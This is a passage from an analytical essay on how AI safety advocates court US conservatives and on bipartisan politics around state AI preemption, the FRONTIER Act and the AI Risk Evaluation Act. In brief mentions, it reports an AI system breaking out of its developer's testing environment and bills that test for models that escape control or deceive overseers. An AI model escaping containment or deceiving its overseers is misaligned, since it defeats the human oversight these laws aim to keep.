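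Dagan and Teles objected more broadly to this approach, writing in 2012 that policy change led by experts and moderates was "on the brink of extinction" because so few people remained in the political centre. A commission of former officials is a good example of what they meant. The biodefense commission's Republicans also belong to an earlier generation. Ridge said he would vote for Biden in 2020, and Fred Upton, another commissioner, voted to impeach Trump in 2021. They can speak with authority about how government works, but Trump's supporters are unlikely to accept their word that a policy is conservative.

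The commission's record shows that the centrist approach still produces some results. It works best when an official can adopt a proposal without upsetting anyone. It has been less successful at persuading presidents to give up control over their own staff or to keep spending after a crisis.

### How AI compares

| | Criminal justice reform | Biodefense | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public attention | Low when reform succeeded, high after 2020 | Low except during outbreaks | High and rising in 2026 |
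| Cost to the parties | Republicans gave up a successful campaign issue, and Democrats risked looking soft | Small, mostly money and White House attention | Republicans would limit an industry close to Trump, and Democrats disagree on the details |
| Organised opposition | Some prosecutors, police groups and conservative politicians | Very little | AI companies and investors with large political budgets |
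| Who supplied the expertise | State data analysts, think tanks and former prisoners | Former officials and their staff | AI companies and a mostly left-leaning research community |

Some of the conditions that helped prison reform also hold for AI. Both parties have their own reasons to act. Republicans may act out of concern about China or children, or out of distrust of large technology companies, while Democrats may want to protect consumers or limit corporate power. The alliance that defeated a proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025 relied on this kind of overlap. Republicans also have less of a record to reverse than they did on crime, because they had campaigned on longer sentences for decades, while AI safety became a partisan label only after 2023.

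Finding trusted conservatives to make the case is harder. Nolan had written harsh sentencing laws, and that record helped him persuade other conservatives at least as much as his words did. His closest equivalent in AI would be an investor or official who had fought regulation and then changed sides. A left-leaning researcher who has learned to talk about China would not have the same effect. Experiments on persuading people across party lines study the wording of an argument, so they don't measure the effect of the speaker's record.

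AI policy also has no example like Texas's criminal justice reforms. The best-known AI safety laws come from California and New York, which gives Republican legislators elsewhere a reason to reject them. A law in a strongly Republican state would make a better example, but it would take years to show that it worked, because a state can't count the AI disasters a law prevented as easily as it counts its prisoners each year.

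Discreet funding would probably work less well for AI than it did for prison reform. Critics of the Horizon Fellowship and CSET have spent years tracing Open Philanthropy's money, so a conservative AI group that hid a liberal donor would risk losing its credibility when the connection came out. The biodefense commission is a better model. It names Open Philanthropy as a funder in its announcements, and its Republican co-chair has publicly acknowledged how much the commission depends on that support.

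AI policy advocates may also have less time. About twenty years passed between Nolan's first approaches to conservatives and the First Step Act, while Congress may vote on a major AI law in 2027. Advocates who start building relationships now can't repeat Nolan's sequence of small, easy bills before then, but they could begin with proposals that already have sponsors in both parties.

AI gets more public attention than biodefense, where proposals tend to stall because few voters ask for them. But attention can also end a coalition, as attention to crime ended the one for criminal justice reform. An AI disaster might not bring the parties together. COVID-19 was the kind of event the biodefense commission had warned about, and it left Americans more divided over public health.

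The clearest difference is in money and organised opposition. The biotechnology industry had a seat on the biodefense panel, and companies that sell vaccines and detectors stand to gain from the panel's advice. Prison companies once belonged to the American Legislative Exchange Council, an influential network of conservative state legislators, but by 2012 none were members and the council was promoting bills to reduce prison populations. Police groups had more power than prison companies to stop the First Step Act, and its drafters won some of them over by including exceptions.

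AI developers and their investors have far more money at stake. Andreessen and Horowitz's $50 million for Leading the Future is more than two and a half times what Open Philanthropy gave the biodefense commission in a decade. Politicians who support AI rules may therefore face expensive advertising against them at the next election, a risk that supporters of a biodefense strategy did not face.

A similar bargain may be possible on AI because the industry is divided, and Anthropic has spent money to support regulation. A bill could exempt small developers or accept test results that companies already produce, which would leave fewer firms with a reason to fight it. These concessions could not win over investors who object to any binding rule, and each exemption would leave some models untested.

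## Arguments for AI safety addressed to conservatives

Since the 2024 election, several people have tried to give conservatives their own reasons to reduce AI risk, based on national strength, family life or religious faith. Prison reformers won over conservatives in a similar way, by letting each group support the same bill for its own reasons. The people making these arguments about AI disagree about policy. Some want the United States to keep building advanced AI at full speed while spending much more on safety research, and others want everyone to stop building it.

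### Safety as a source of national strength

AE Studio, the company whose survey found hardly any conservatives among AI safety researchers, spent months before the 2024 election talking to Republican lawmakers, congressional staff and think tank researchers. That November it set out its arguments in *Making a conservative case for alignment*, a post for AI safety researchers who might want to have similar conversations.

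One argument appeals to conservatives' desire to protect the institutions and achievements they have inherited, all of which an AI system beyond human control could destroy. This is hard to dispute if such a system is likely, but one reader who votes for conservatives replied that most conservatives think it very unlikely. In this reader's view, the right ignores new warnings because it has heard the left exaggerate so many dangers. The reader also thought the word "alignment" caused suspicion, because conservatives assume that left-leaning companies will align AI with the companies' values rather than the user's.

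AE Studio's second argument was that safety research is part of winning the race with China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. The United States would gain little by building AGI first if the system then escaped American control. One commenter worried about encouraging a race at all, since the party most hostile to China would be the least willing to end one. Another pointed out that Ronald Reagan signed arms control agreements with the Soviet Union, so a hawkish president can make a deal if it clearly serves American interests and inspectors can verify it. Reagan's agreements are a good precedent, but AE Studio recommended that the United States lead from strength rather than seek accommodation, and a president who accepted its argument would have little reason to start negotiating.

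The most ambitious argument was that safety research can make AI more useful. Researchers call the extra cost or lost performance from making a system safe an "alignment tax". AE Studio hoped for a negative tax from techniques that make systems both safer and more capable. It expected Republicans to reject any large positive tax and said that a conservative approach did not require slowing down.

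One commenter called this wishful thinking, arguing that alignment techniques improve today's models partly because the models would otherwise be unable to do what their users want. A far more capable system would already be able to behave as intended. The difficulty would be making sure that it did, and the commenter saw no reason why solving that problem should also improve performance. The commenter thought it at least ten times more likely that Republicans would accept a costly safety measure than that alignment research would cover its own costs in the most dangerous systems.

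In 2026, the Commerce Department issued a directive to Anthropic, and the Senate held talks about blocking unsafe releases. Both suggest that the commenter was right about Republicans. AE Studio seems to have conceded more than it needed to by telling Republicans that safety would not slow anything down.

The company also had an interest in what it recommended, because it does unconventional alignment research and asked for large public funding of such work, possibly on the scale of the Manhattan Project. AE Studio acknowledges this in a footnote and says it had been reluctant to promote its own line of work in Washington until others advised it to be more direct. The disclosure is to its credit, but the only evidence that lawmakers liked the idea is the company's own account of the meetings. A sympathetic reader worried that Congress might fund the project for safety, and that someone more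 interested in beating China might then be put in charge and spend the money on making AI more powerful.

### Dean Ball's case for a narrow agenda

Dean Ball published an essay in Hyperdimensional the same month, also aimed at AI safety advocates, many of whom saw Trump's victory as a disaster. He thought Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take the largest risks seriously, because of how the two parties work.

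Ball borrowed the term "everything-bagel liberalism" from the columnist Ezra Klein. It describes the habit of adding many other goals to one programme, so that a plan to build chip factories must also create union jobs and fight climate change. Ball also cited the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins, who describe the Democratic Party as a coalition of social groups and the Republican Party as the vehicle of an ideological movement. Each Democratic group wants something specific from a bill, while Republican leaders attract support by declaring loyalty to broad values. A Republican government could therefore hire good technical staff and let them study catastrophic risk without adding other goals.

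Ball called this an opportunity, not a prediction. Republicans attach their own causes to technical policy too. For example, the AI Action Plan later included a rule against ideological bias in language models. Ball also wanted the government to study catastrophic risk and hold off on strict rules, which is less regulation than AI safety advocates want.

### Geoffrey Miller's case for stopping

In September 2025 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who had complained about political imbalance among effective altruists, spoke about AI risks at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. About 1,200 people had registered, including many administration staff. The other speakers included several senators and the director of national intelligence. Miller published the text as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025).

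Miller's subject was superintelligence, which he defined as AI vastly smarter than all the humans who have ever lived. He put the chance that it would wipe out humanity well above 50%. But he had noticed that many people are oddly unmoved by extinction, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived and the AI industry got what it wanted:

- AI tutors would teach children the values of the companies that made them, which he described as leftist, secular and globalist.
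- AI systems and robots would take every existing job and learn new ones faster than people could, so families would live on welfare for as long as AI companies agreed to pay for it.
- Young people used to a perfectly attentive AI partner would lose interest in marrying a human one.
- Developers with no religion of their own would treat superintelligence as a god.

He also compared AI systems to immigrants who would take American jobs, multiply without limit and never assimilate. The comparison probably suited his audience, but it would make the talk unusable with most Democrats.

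Miller's talk has an advantage over AE Studio's case in that listeners can accept it without believing that AI could cause human extinction. They do have to believe that AI will eventually do everything people can do. Someone who doubts this can still worry about cheating students and AI companions, which already exist, but has much less reason to support Miller's remedy. He wanted strict laws and treaties to shut down all development of superintelligence worldwide, and he wanted the people building it to be treated as traitors to the nation and "apostates to our faith".

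Miller answered the usual objection about China by saying that the United States and China are racing off a cliff, and that once both see this, neither has any reason to cheat on a ban. The argument holds only if both governments are convinced that nobody could control a superintelligence. A government that thought it had a fair chance of controlling one would still be tempted to build it in secret.

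Kaj Sotala, a commenter who liked appealing to conservatives in their own language, objected that much of Miller's talk demonised people in AI safety. Miller had included "Rationalists", the community around the LessWrong forum, among the people he said worship technology. Sotala expected that this would lead listeners to discount the opinions of those who know most about technical safety. Miller replied that laws and treaties would not be enough, that moral stigma was the main form of social power available, and that technical safety work often just helps companies look responsible.

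That reply makes sense if the goal is a worldwide ban, which depends more on public anger than on engineers. It makes less sense if Congress is going to write testing rules in 2027, because many of the people who could design the tests belong to the community Miller was attacking.

### Religious arguments

AE Studio's post never mentioned Christianity, and one reader took this to mean the company did not understand how most conservatives think. AE Studio replied that it was trying to persuade policymakers and thinkers in Washington, who are not typical conservatives. But those policymakers depend on religious voters, and some of the right's most determined opposition to AI has since come from religious conservatives.

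In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* (Woolf, 2025), Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaign strategist who now runs an AI safety group, describes a religious objection to building AI that surpasses humans. He says many evangelicals believe that God made humans in his own image and gave them a special place on Earth, and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind one of the most blasphemous things a person could do.

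Belief in human dignity evidently leads other Christians to milder conclusions than a total ban. In May 2025 a group of ministers wrote to the White House that they did not want the AI revolution to slow down and hoped to see it "accelerating responsibly". One of them, the pastor and educator Jeff Grenell, told Woolf that he lets his students use AI to outline a sermon but not to write it.

The community's history makes this argument hard for most AI safety researchers to use. One commenter on AE Studio's post recalled that early LessWrong writing was militantly atheist and treated religion as its main example of irrational thinking. Miller agreed that people in the field had been too dismissive of religion to reach believers. He had been an atheist for several decades and now calls himself an agnostic. One reader asked whether it was manipulative of him to talk as if he shared the conference's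 fear of atheism, and he answered that his real objection was to people who look forward to machines replacing humanity.

A few conservative alignment researchers have instead addressed their colleagues about what a safe AI should do. They say most alignment plans assume that a good future has little conflict or discomfort, but they think disagreement and limits give life much of its meaning. Just as a parent who never says no raises a spoiled child, they argue, an AI that removed every painful restriction would also remove loyalty, discipline and the customs that hold communities together. They would prefer AI that supports lasting institutions and helps people argue within them.

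The main objection was that economic competition would end old customs once very capable AI existed, whatever its designers intended. The researchers replied that they were still working out what future to aim for and had no plan for getting there. Their argument includes no proposal that a senator could vote for, but it shows that conservatives working in the field could raise questions about its goals as well as help promote them.

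### Does it matter who makes the argument?

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a post on the same forum, recommends giving each political tribe "a native reason to care". Psychologists call the general technique moral reframing, which means arguing for a position from the listener's moral values when they differ from the speaker's. In the best-known experiments, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that conservatives became more favourable to environmental protection after reading a message about purity and contamination, which largely closed the gap with liberals. They later found that the technique also worked on other issues and on liberals, for instance when they defended military spending on grounds of fairness.

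These results make it plausible that a message about faith or sovereignty would persuade conservatives better than one about global welfare, but they are weak evidence about lobbying. The participants read short texts about subjects other than AI and then answered questions, whereas a Senate aide meets the person making the argument and can look up their employer, donations and old posts. David Shor found that large majorities in both parties already want the government to act, so Republican voters may not need much persuading.

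AE Studio thought the speaker mattered a great deal. It reported that lawmakers were receptive when its staff approached them as genuine members of their own side. It wanted more real conservatives to do this work, "not just people who are kinda pretending to be", and warned others against faking allegiance. The reader who votes for conservatives said the speaker matters because it is hard to tell when a political opponent is trying to trick you. People are therefore wary of any argument from an opponent, however well it fits their values, but not of the same argument from an ally.

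No one compared conservative and liberal visitors making the same pitch, so AE Studio's conclusion is based on its own impressions. But it agrees with what Dagan and Teles found in the prison campaign, where conservatives listened to Pat Nolan because of who he was. Some people on the left reach the same conclusion out of honesty. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, a left-leaning writer suggests several ways to interest right-wingers in AI safety but refuses to pretend to be one.

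The way AE Studio runs its meetings with lawmakers may be as useful as its arguments. Its staff first explained how little anyone understands about the inside of an AI model and how quickly capabilities had grown, without asking for a particular policy. Lawmakers then began to suggest policies themselves, such as more money for the government's testing institute. A liberal engineer could give the same briefing, but a conservative would probably find it easier to get the appointment.

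### Three camps on the right

*The American Conservative*'s "How AI Is Splitting the Right", published in August 2026, divides conservatives into three camps, including the Skeptics and the techno-optimists. The Skeptics, who are mostly religious or populist, fear for workers, children and local communities, and distrust the concentration of power in a few technology companies. Senator Josh Hawley and Governors Ron DeSantis and Spencer Cox have voiced these concerns, and this camp welcomed Pope Leo XIV's recent encyclical on technology, *Magnifica humanitas*. The techno-optimists, such as David Sacks, Marc Andreessen and Dean Ball, expect enormous benefits from AI and want few restrictions on it. They are the smallest camp but have money and access to the White House.

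Most elected Republicans belong to neither camp. They favour business and growth, have no strong views on AI and often know little about it. They usually side with the techno-optimists, but will make small concessions, such as asking data centres to pay more for their electricity. The American Conservative places Ted Cruz in this middle camp, as someone who has tried to balance the competing interests.

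The match between arguments and camps below is a judgement based on what each camp already wants.

| Argument | What should happen to AI development | Most receptive camp |
|---|---|---|
| AE Studio, 2024 | Continue at full speed, with far more public money for safety research | Techno-optimists and the middle |
| Dean Ball, 2024 | Continue, while the government studies the largest risks | Techno-optimists and the middle |
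| Ministers' letter, 2025 | Speed up, but responsibly | The middle and some Skeptics |
| Geoffrey Miller, 2025 | Stop work on superintelligence everywhere | Skeptics |

An advocate can't use all of these arguments at once. AE Studio thought investors like Andreessen could come to support and even fund alignment research, while Miller wanted to destroy the industry's influence in Washington. So far, Andreessen has instead funded super PACs that oppose most AI regulation. An office that hears from both Miller and AE Studio may conclude that "AI safety" has no settled meaning, or that its advocates will say whatever suits the listener.

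Few of these arguments were written for the middle camp, although it has the most votes. Its members aren't hostile to the AI industry or excited about superintelligence. A limited testing rule for national security that leaves most companies unaffected would probably suit them better than a Manhattan Project for AI or a worldwide ban.

### A bargain with the tech right, or an alliance with populists?

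AI safety advocates have also had to decide which Republicans to work with. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* (October 2025), Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, proposed a deal with the tech right, the investors and officials whom The American Conservative calls techno-optimists. Congress would pass strong but narrow safety rules for the most advanced models, and in exchange advocates would accept broad preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making many of their own AI laws.

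Dean Ball had already offered a version of this in *Be It Enacted*, which included a requirement that leading developers disclose their safety practices. Leicht thought safety advocates would need more, such as light testing before release, because California law already required much of what Ball was offering. Leicht wanted the two sides to negotiate quietly at first, since either would lose allies if it made an offer in public and the talks failed.

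His case depended on a forecast that, as voters came to care about AI, politicians would concentrate on jobs and child safety and lose interest in catastrophic risk. Groups that had joined a broad alliance against preemption would then find that their allies had no reason to defend a clause about dangerous models when a bill was close to passing. The tech right would lose influence too, so both sides had a reason to settle early.

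A week later Leicht explained why he preferred the tech right to the populists who might replace it. He argued that the tech right understands the technology, and that it had produced an action plan with some useful safety measures when it could have produced a manifesto against regulation. Populists, he thought, would restrict AI in ways that slowed growth without making the most powerful systems safer. He gave little weight to the safety proposals in a bill from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, because senators can support almost anything in a bill that won't pass. He also argued that a divided Republican coalition is useful to outsiders, who can sometimes get one camp to block the other.

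In the same essay, Leicht explains why Sacks attacked effective altruists more than he attacked populists, who are more hostile to technology. Criticising people who worry about jobs or children would start a fight with powerful Republicans. Attacking AI safety carried no such risk, because "there are no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators". If Leicht is right, even a small number of respected Republicans in the field would make such attacks politically riskier. This is a better practical reason for recruiting conservatives than most of the arguments about framing, and it holds even if the recruits persuade no one.

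In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented a draft bill that would set federal safety rules, fund the government's testing centre and preempt many state laws. Prominent AI safety groups rejected it. Leicht, in *The Flood* (2026), gives two reasons. The groups believed that waiting would bring a better offer. They had also built an alliance ranging from Democratic activists to right-wing populists, and most of its members would never trade state laws for narrow safety rules.

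He considers both reasons defensible. Some experts who were open to a bargain also disliked this one. LawAI, a legal research organisation, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said it should not pass as written. LawAI said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

*Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* (2026) makes a positive case for working with populists. It argues that the populist movement will grow whatever AI safety advocates do, and that large political changes come from movements. Its example is the Civil Rights Act, which a mass movement did help to pass. But the paper credits the law to a conservative president, and Lyndon Johnson was a liberal Democrat, so the example is a poor one for conservative politics. Populists can also bring Republicans more useful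 votes than the tech right can. Leicht himself observed that software engineers are few and live in a state Republicans won't win, whereas Christian conservatives and populists bring voters in places the party needs.

So far the decision to wait looks better than Leicht expected. He had predicted that rules on the most advanced models would become less likely after the midterms. Instead, senior Republican senators were negotiating over such rules before the election, and Democrats now control both houses. However, no law has passed, and the election result doesn't prove that the earlier offer was bad.

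The election also changed how each ally can help. Democrats still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto what passes. Skeptics such as Hawley could provide a few of those votes, though they may want rules on jobs or children in return. The tech right has few votes but can still advise the president to sign or veto, though Sacks and Ball have left the administration. The remaining votes would have to come from the middle camp.

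Leicht had moved towards a similar view by July 2026. He still regretted the rejection of the draft, but he no longer relied on a single bargain. He wrote that the case for AI safety "must be available in all languages" because a bill would need 60 votes. He wanted separate organisations for different parts of each party, including one that supported strict national security controls on the most advanced models and free markets for everything else. These organisations would disagree publicly about preemption, jobs and many other issues, but each could explain the safety rules to its own side.

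## The votes on barring state AI laws

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against barring states from regulating AI. Groups that work on AI risk helped defeat the ban and often cite the vote as proof that both parties will support them, but most of those who defeated it had other reasons for opposing it. The ban's opponents have since found it harder to agree on what Congress should do instead.

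### How the ban got into the budget bill and out again

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending bill. Congress used reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget measures pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. The House passed the bill by one vote on 22 May. According to Woolf, opposition to the AI clause grew mostly after that vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist Republican from Georgia, said she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

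Ted Cruz was the ban's strongest supporter in the Senate. Reconciliation bills can contain only budget measures, so he rewrote the ban as a condition for states to get certain federal broadband money. Josh Hawley of Missouri was one of the first Republicans to demand the ban's removal, and Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin joined him. Republicans held 53 seats, so they could lose three senators and still win with the vice president's vote.

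Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee became the fourth. She had first negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws. Former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and others complained angrily to her office, and the deal collapsed. Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then proposed an amendment to delete the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against the amendment.

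Woolf's account names no congressional aides, so it's hard to say what staff contributed. Outside Congress, Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote an open letter asking the Senate to remove the clause. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other governors wrote to congressional leaders against it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the AI Policy Network, two advocacy groups that work with both parties, also opposed the ban.

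### Six reasons for one vote

Paxton, who had been a teacher and school counsellor for more than 20 years, cared most about children. Texas had just passed laws to protect them from harmful uses of AI, and its legislature would not meet again in regular session for two years, so it could not respond quickly if those laws were barred. She wanted Texas to keep regulation light but would not "beta-test on our kids".

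Greene and the governors objected on states' rights grounds. In their letter, the governors endorsed Trump's aim of American dominance in AI and objected only to the loss of state power. Blackburn was also defending musicians. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 against AI copies of a performer's voice. She said the compromise could still let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives.

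Bannon and senators on the left such as Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders shared a distrust of those companies. Bannon told the Wall Street Journal that "tech bros" could not go without regulation for a decade. Unions wanted states to be able to protect workers. AI risk was the main concern of some advocacy groups and a few activists, but of hardly any of the Republicans who decided the outcome. Greene came closest to expressing that concern when she warned that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

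### What the vote proves

Some of the 99 senators who voted to delete the ban had supported it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Woolf that by one in the morning everyone had realised "the votes weren't there". Supporters then had nothing to gain by voting to keep it, and Cruz voted to delete his own clause. Before that point, about four Republican senators were known to oppose the ban, which was just enough to defeat it.

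The vote shows that a few Republicans with different complaints can defeat something the AI industry badly wants, even when their own party controls Congress. It doesn't show that 99 senators want AI rules, let alone fear a catastrophe. A senator who thought AI would never be dangerous could have voted the same way to protect state power or the country music industry.

Public opinion is better evidence that both parties want regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But that question also covers every kind of harm, from fake pornography to lost jobs.

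The allies' motives made little practical difference to people worried about AI risk in July 2025. Senators who opposed the ban out of concern for children and musicians also preserved the chance for states to pass the first laws on catastrophic risk from the most powerful models. California's governor signed one that September and New York's signed another in December. The ban would have blocked both.

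### The second attempt and the executive order

Trump and his allies revived the proposal to bar state AI laws in November 2025. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, described Republicans as "openly split". Greene repeated her states' rights argument. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, blamed David Sacks for the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy and wanted the president to listen to religious people, workers and child-safety advocates. Supporters tried and failed to attach the ban to the annual defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

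Trump then acted without Congress, so the senators who had defeated the moratorium could not vote his order down. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some broadband money to states with AI laws that the administration considers "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports objections from the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia. Lawsuits may eventually stop the order.

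The administration has since had some success in the states. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The suits probably weren't the only reason, because the governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

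In Utah, the White House opposed an AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to manage technology sales at Google. The bill would have made the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and it cleared a committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told the leader of the state senate in February 2026 that the bill was "unfixable", and it died. Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. Many things besides AI affect a primary, but opposing the White House on AI evidently did not ruin his chances.

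### A draft that reunited the opponents of preemption

In the draft Great American AI Act, released on 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered safety rules in exchange for preempting some state AI laws. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and pay for independent audits every six months. For three years, states could not regulate how companies build AI models, but they could still regulate how people use them. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for the federal testing centre, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

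Much of the 2025 coalition came together again to oppose the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI announced its opposition within hours. The president of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, said she would welcome serious rules for dangerous AI but would not accept limits on what states could do for workers. On the right, Congressman Chip Roy of Texas rejected federal preemption outright, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent signed a letter against the preemption clause.

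The near-even split in that letter is impressive, but state legislators of any party have an obvious reason to defend their own powers. ARI's campaign is more revealing because ARI cares about AI risk. According to Leicht, its advertisements against Trahan didn't mention the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht liked the draft, so he isn't a neutral judge of the campaign. But ARI's choice of themes makes sense if most of its allies cared about those harms and very few about frontier models.

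Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group criticized the plan for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Obernolte and Trahan then spent seven weeks revising the safety part of the draft and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons or cyberattacks, serious crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

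Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a preemption clause much narrower than the earlier ones. Under it, states could not impose new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk, but they could still protect minors and regulate the use of AI. The clause was aimed at the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

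This left child-safety groups and unions with much less to lose from preemption than in June, but Congress would replace the state laws that AI safety groups had supported. Public Knowledge, a consumer and internet rights group, backed the revised bill, according to a Trahan statement copied by Capitol Releases. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, ARI welcomed some of the changes but still objected to preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

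### How many sponsors cited catastrophic risk

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes all six. Only Obernolte and Trahan used the words "catastrophic risk", but two others also described severe danger. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, spoke of "a four-alarm fire", and Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, described an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, mostly praised the bill for sparing small companies, and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, mostly wanted to avoid 50 different state laws.

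By a generous count, four of the six cited AI risk, two from each party. Citing it was much more common among them than among the Republicans who defeated the moratorium, partly because anyone sponsoring a bill about catastrophic risk has a reason to mention it.

Houchin's two statements also suggest that events can change how a politician talks about AI. When the June draft came out, she warned that a patchwork of state laws would make the country fall behind China. Seven weeks later, she still wanted the United States to stay ahead of its adversaries, but she also used the escape to argue that companies should have to disclose such incidents. AI safety researchers had been making that argument for years.

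### The AI Risk Evaluation Act

The clearest example of a cross-party bill based on AI risk is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is older than the FRONTIER Act. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, three months after the moratorium vote. It would create a testing programme at the Energy Department and ban developers from releasing their most advanced models unless they took part. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

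The programme would look for signs that a model could escape human control, deceive its overseers or help a foreign adversary build weapons. The energy secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including options for dealing with superintelligence. The bill also lists harms to civil liberties, competition and jobs, so it combines Hawley's populist concerns with AI risk.

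The bill requires testing before release, so the government could intervene earlier than under the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a model only after finding an imminent danger. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the FRONTIER Act's independent auditing system, wants that act to give the government more ways to intervene early.

Hawley's interest in regulating AI isn't only for show, because he had already helped defeat the moratorium when it could have passed. But Leicht was right that a senator risks almost nothing by supporting a bill that is unlikely to pass. The 2026 Senate talks between John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are stronger evidence that the idea has spread, because they involved Republican leaders who could bring a bill to a vote.

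### Where the proposals stand

| Proposal | Main supporters | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | House Republicans, Cruz | The Senate deleted it in July 2025 |
| Ban through the defence bill | Trump and allies in Congress | Failed in late 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365 | Trump | In force |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte, Trahan and four others | Split into separate bills, some of which have cleared committee |
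| FRONTIER Act | The same six | In committee, while Trahan rewrites it |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, with no floor vote |

The pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

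After the election, Trahan began preparing a different version, and on 19 November she published a summary of it. The new version would make the federal rules a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. It would also make companies disclose more about AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico reporting that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

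Trahan's change would satisfy many of the bill's critics, but it would remove most of what Republicans and the industry were getting in return for safety rules. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said at a December panel that companies want one standard for all 50 states (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia, on the same panel, wanted states to keep control over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His position is close to the bargain in the July bill, though he criticised a three-year freeze on state laws.

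Lau and colleagues give Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. If those figures hold, a bill needs four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, rather than the six that the day-after election count suggested. One possible source of support is the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which has two Democratic chairs, one Republican chair and more than two dozen members.

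### Who supplied the expertise

The opponents of the moratorium needed little technical knowledge. Paxton knew schools, the governors knew their own states' laws, and Bannon knew how to pressure a Republican senator. The industry made economic arguments. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but about $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

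Some of the specialists needed for the FRONTIER Act came from the political right. Obernolte is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI. The endorsements Rep. Lori Trahan published included one from a policy director at the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan's office also hosted a TechCongress fellow in 2026, but it is unclear whether the fellow worked on the bill.

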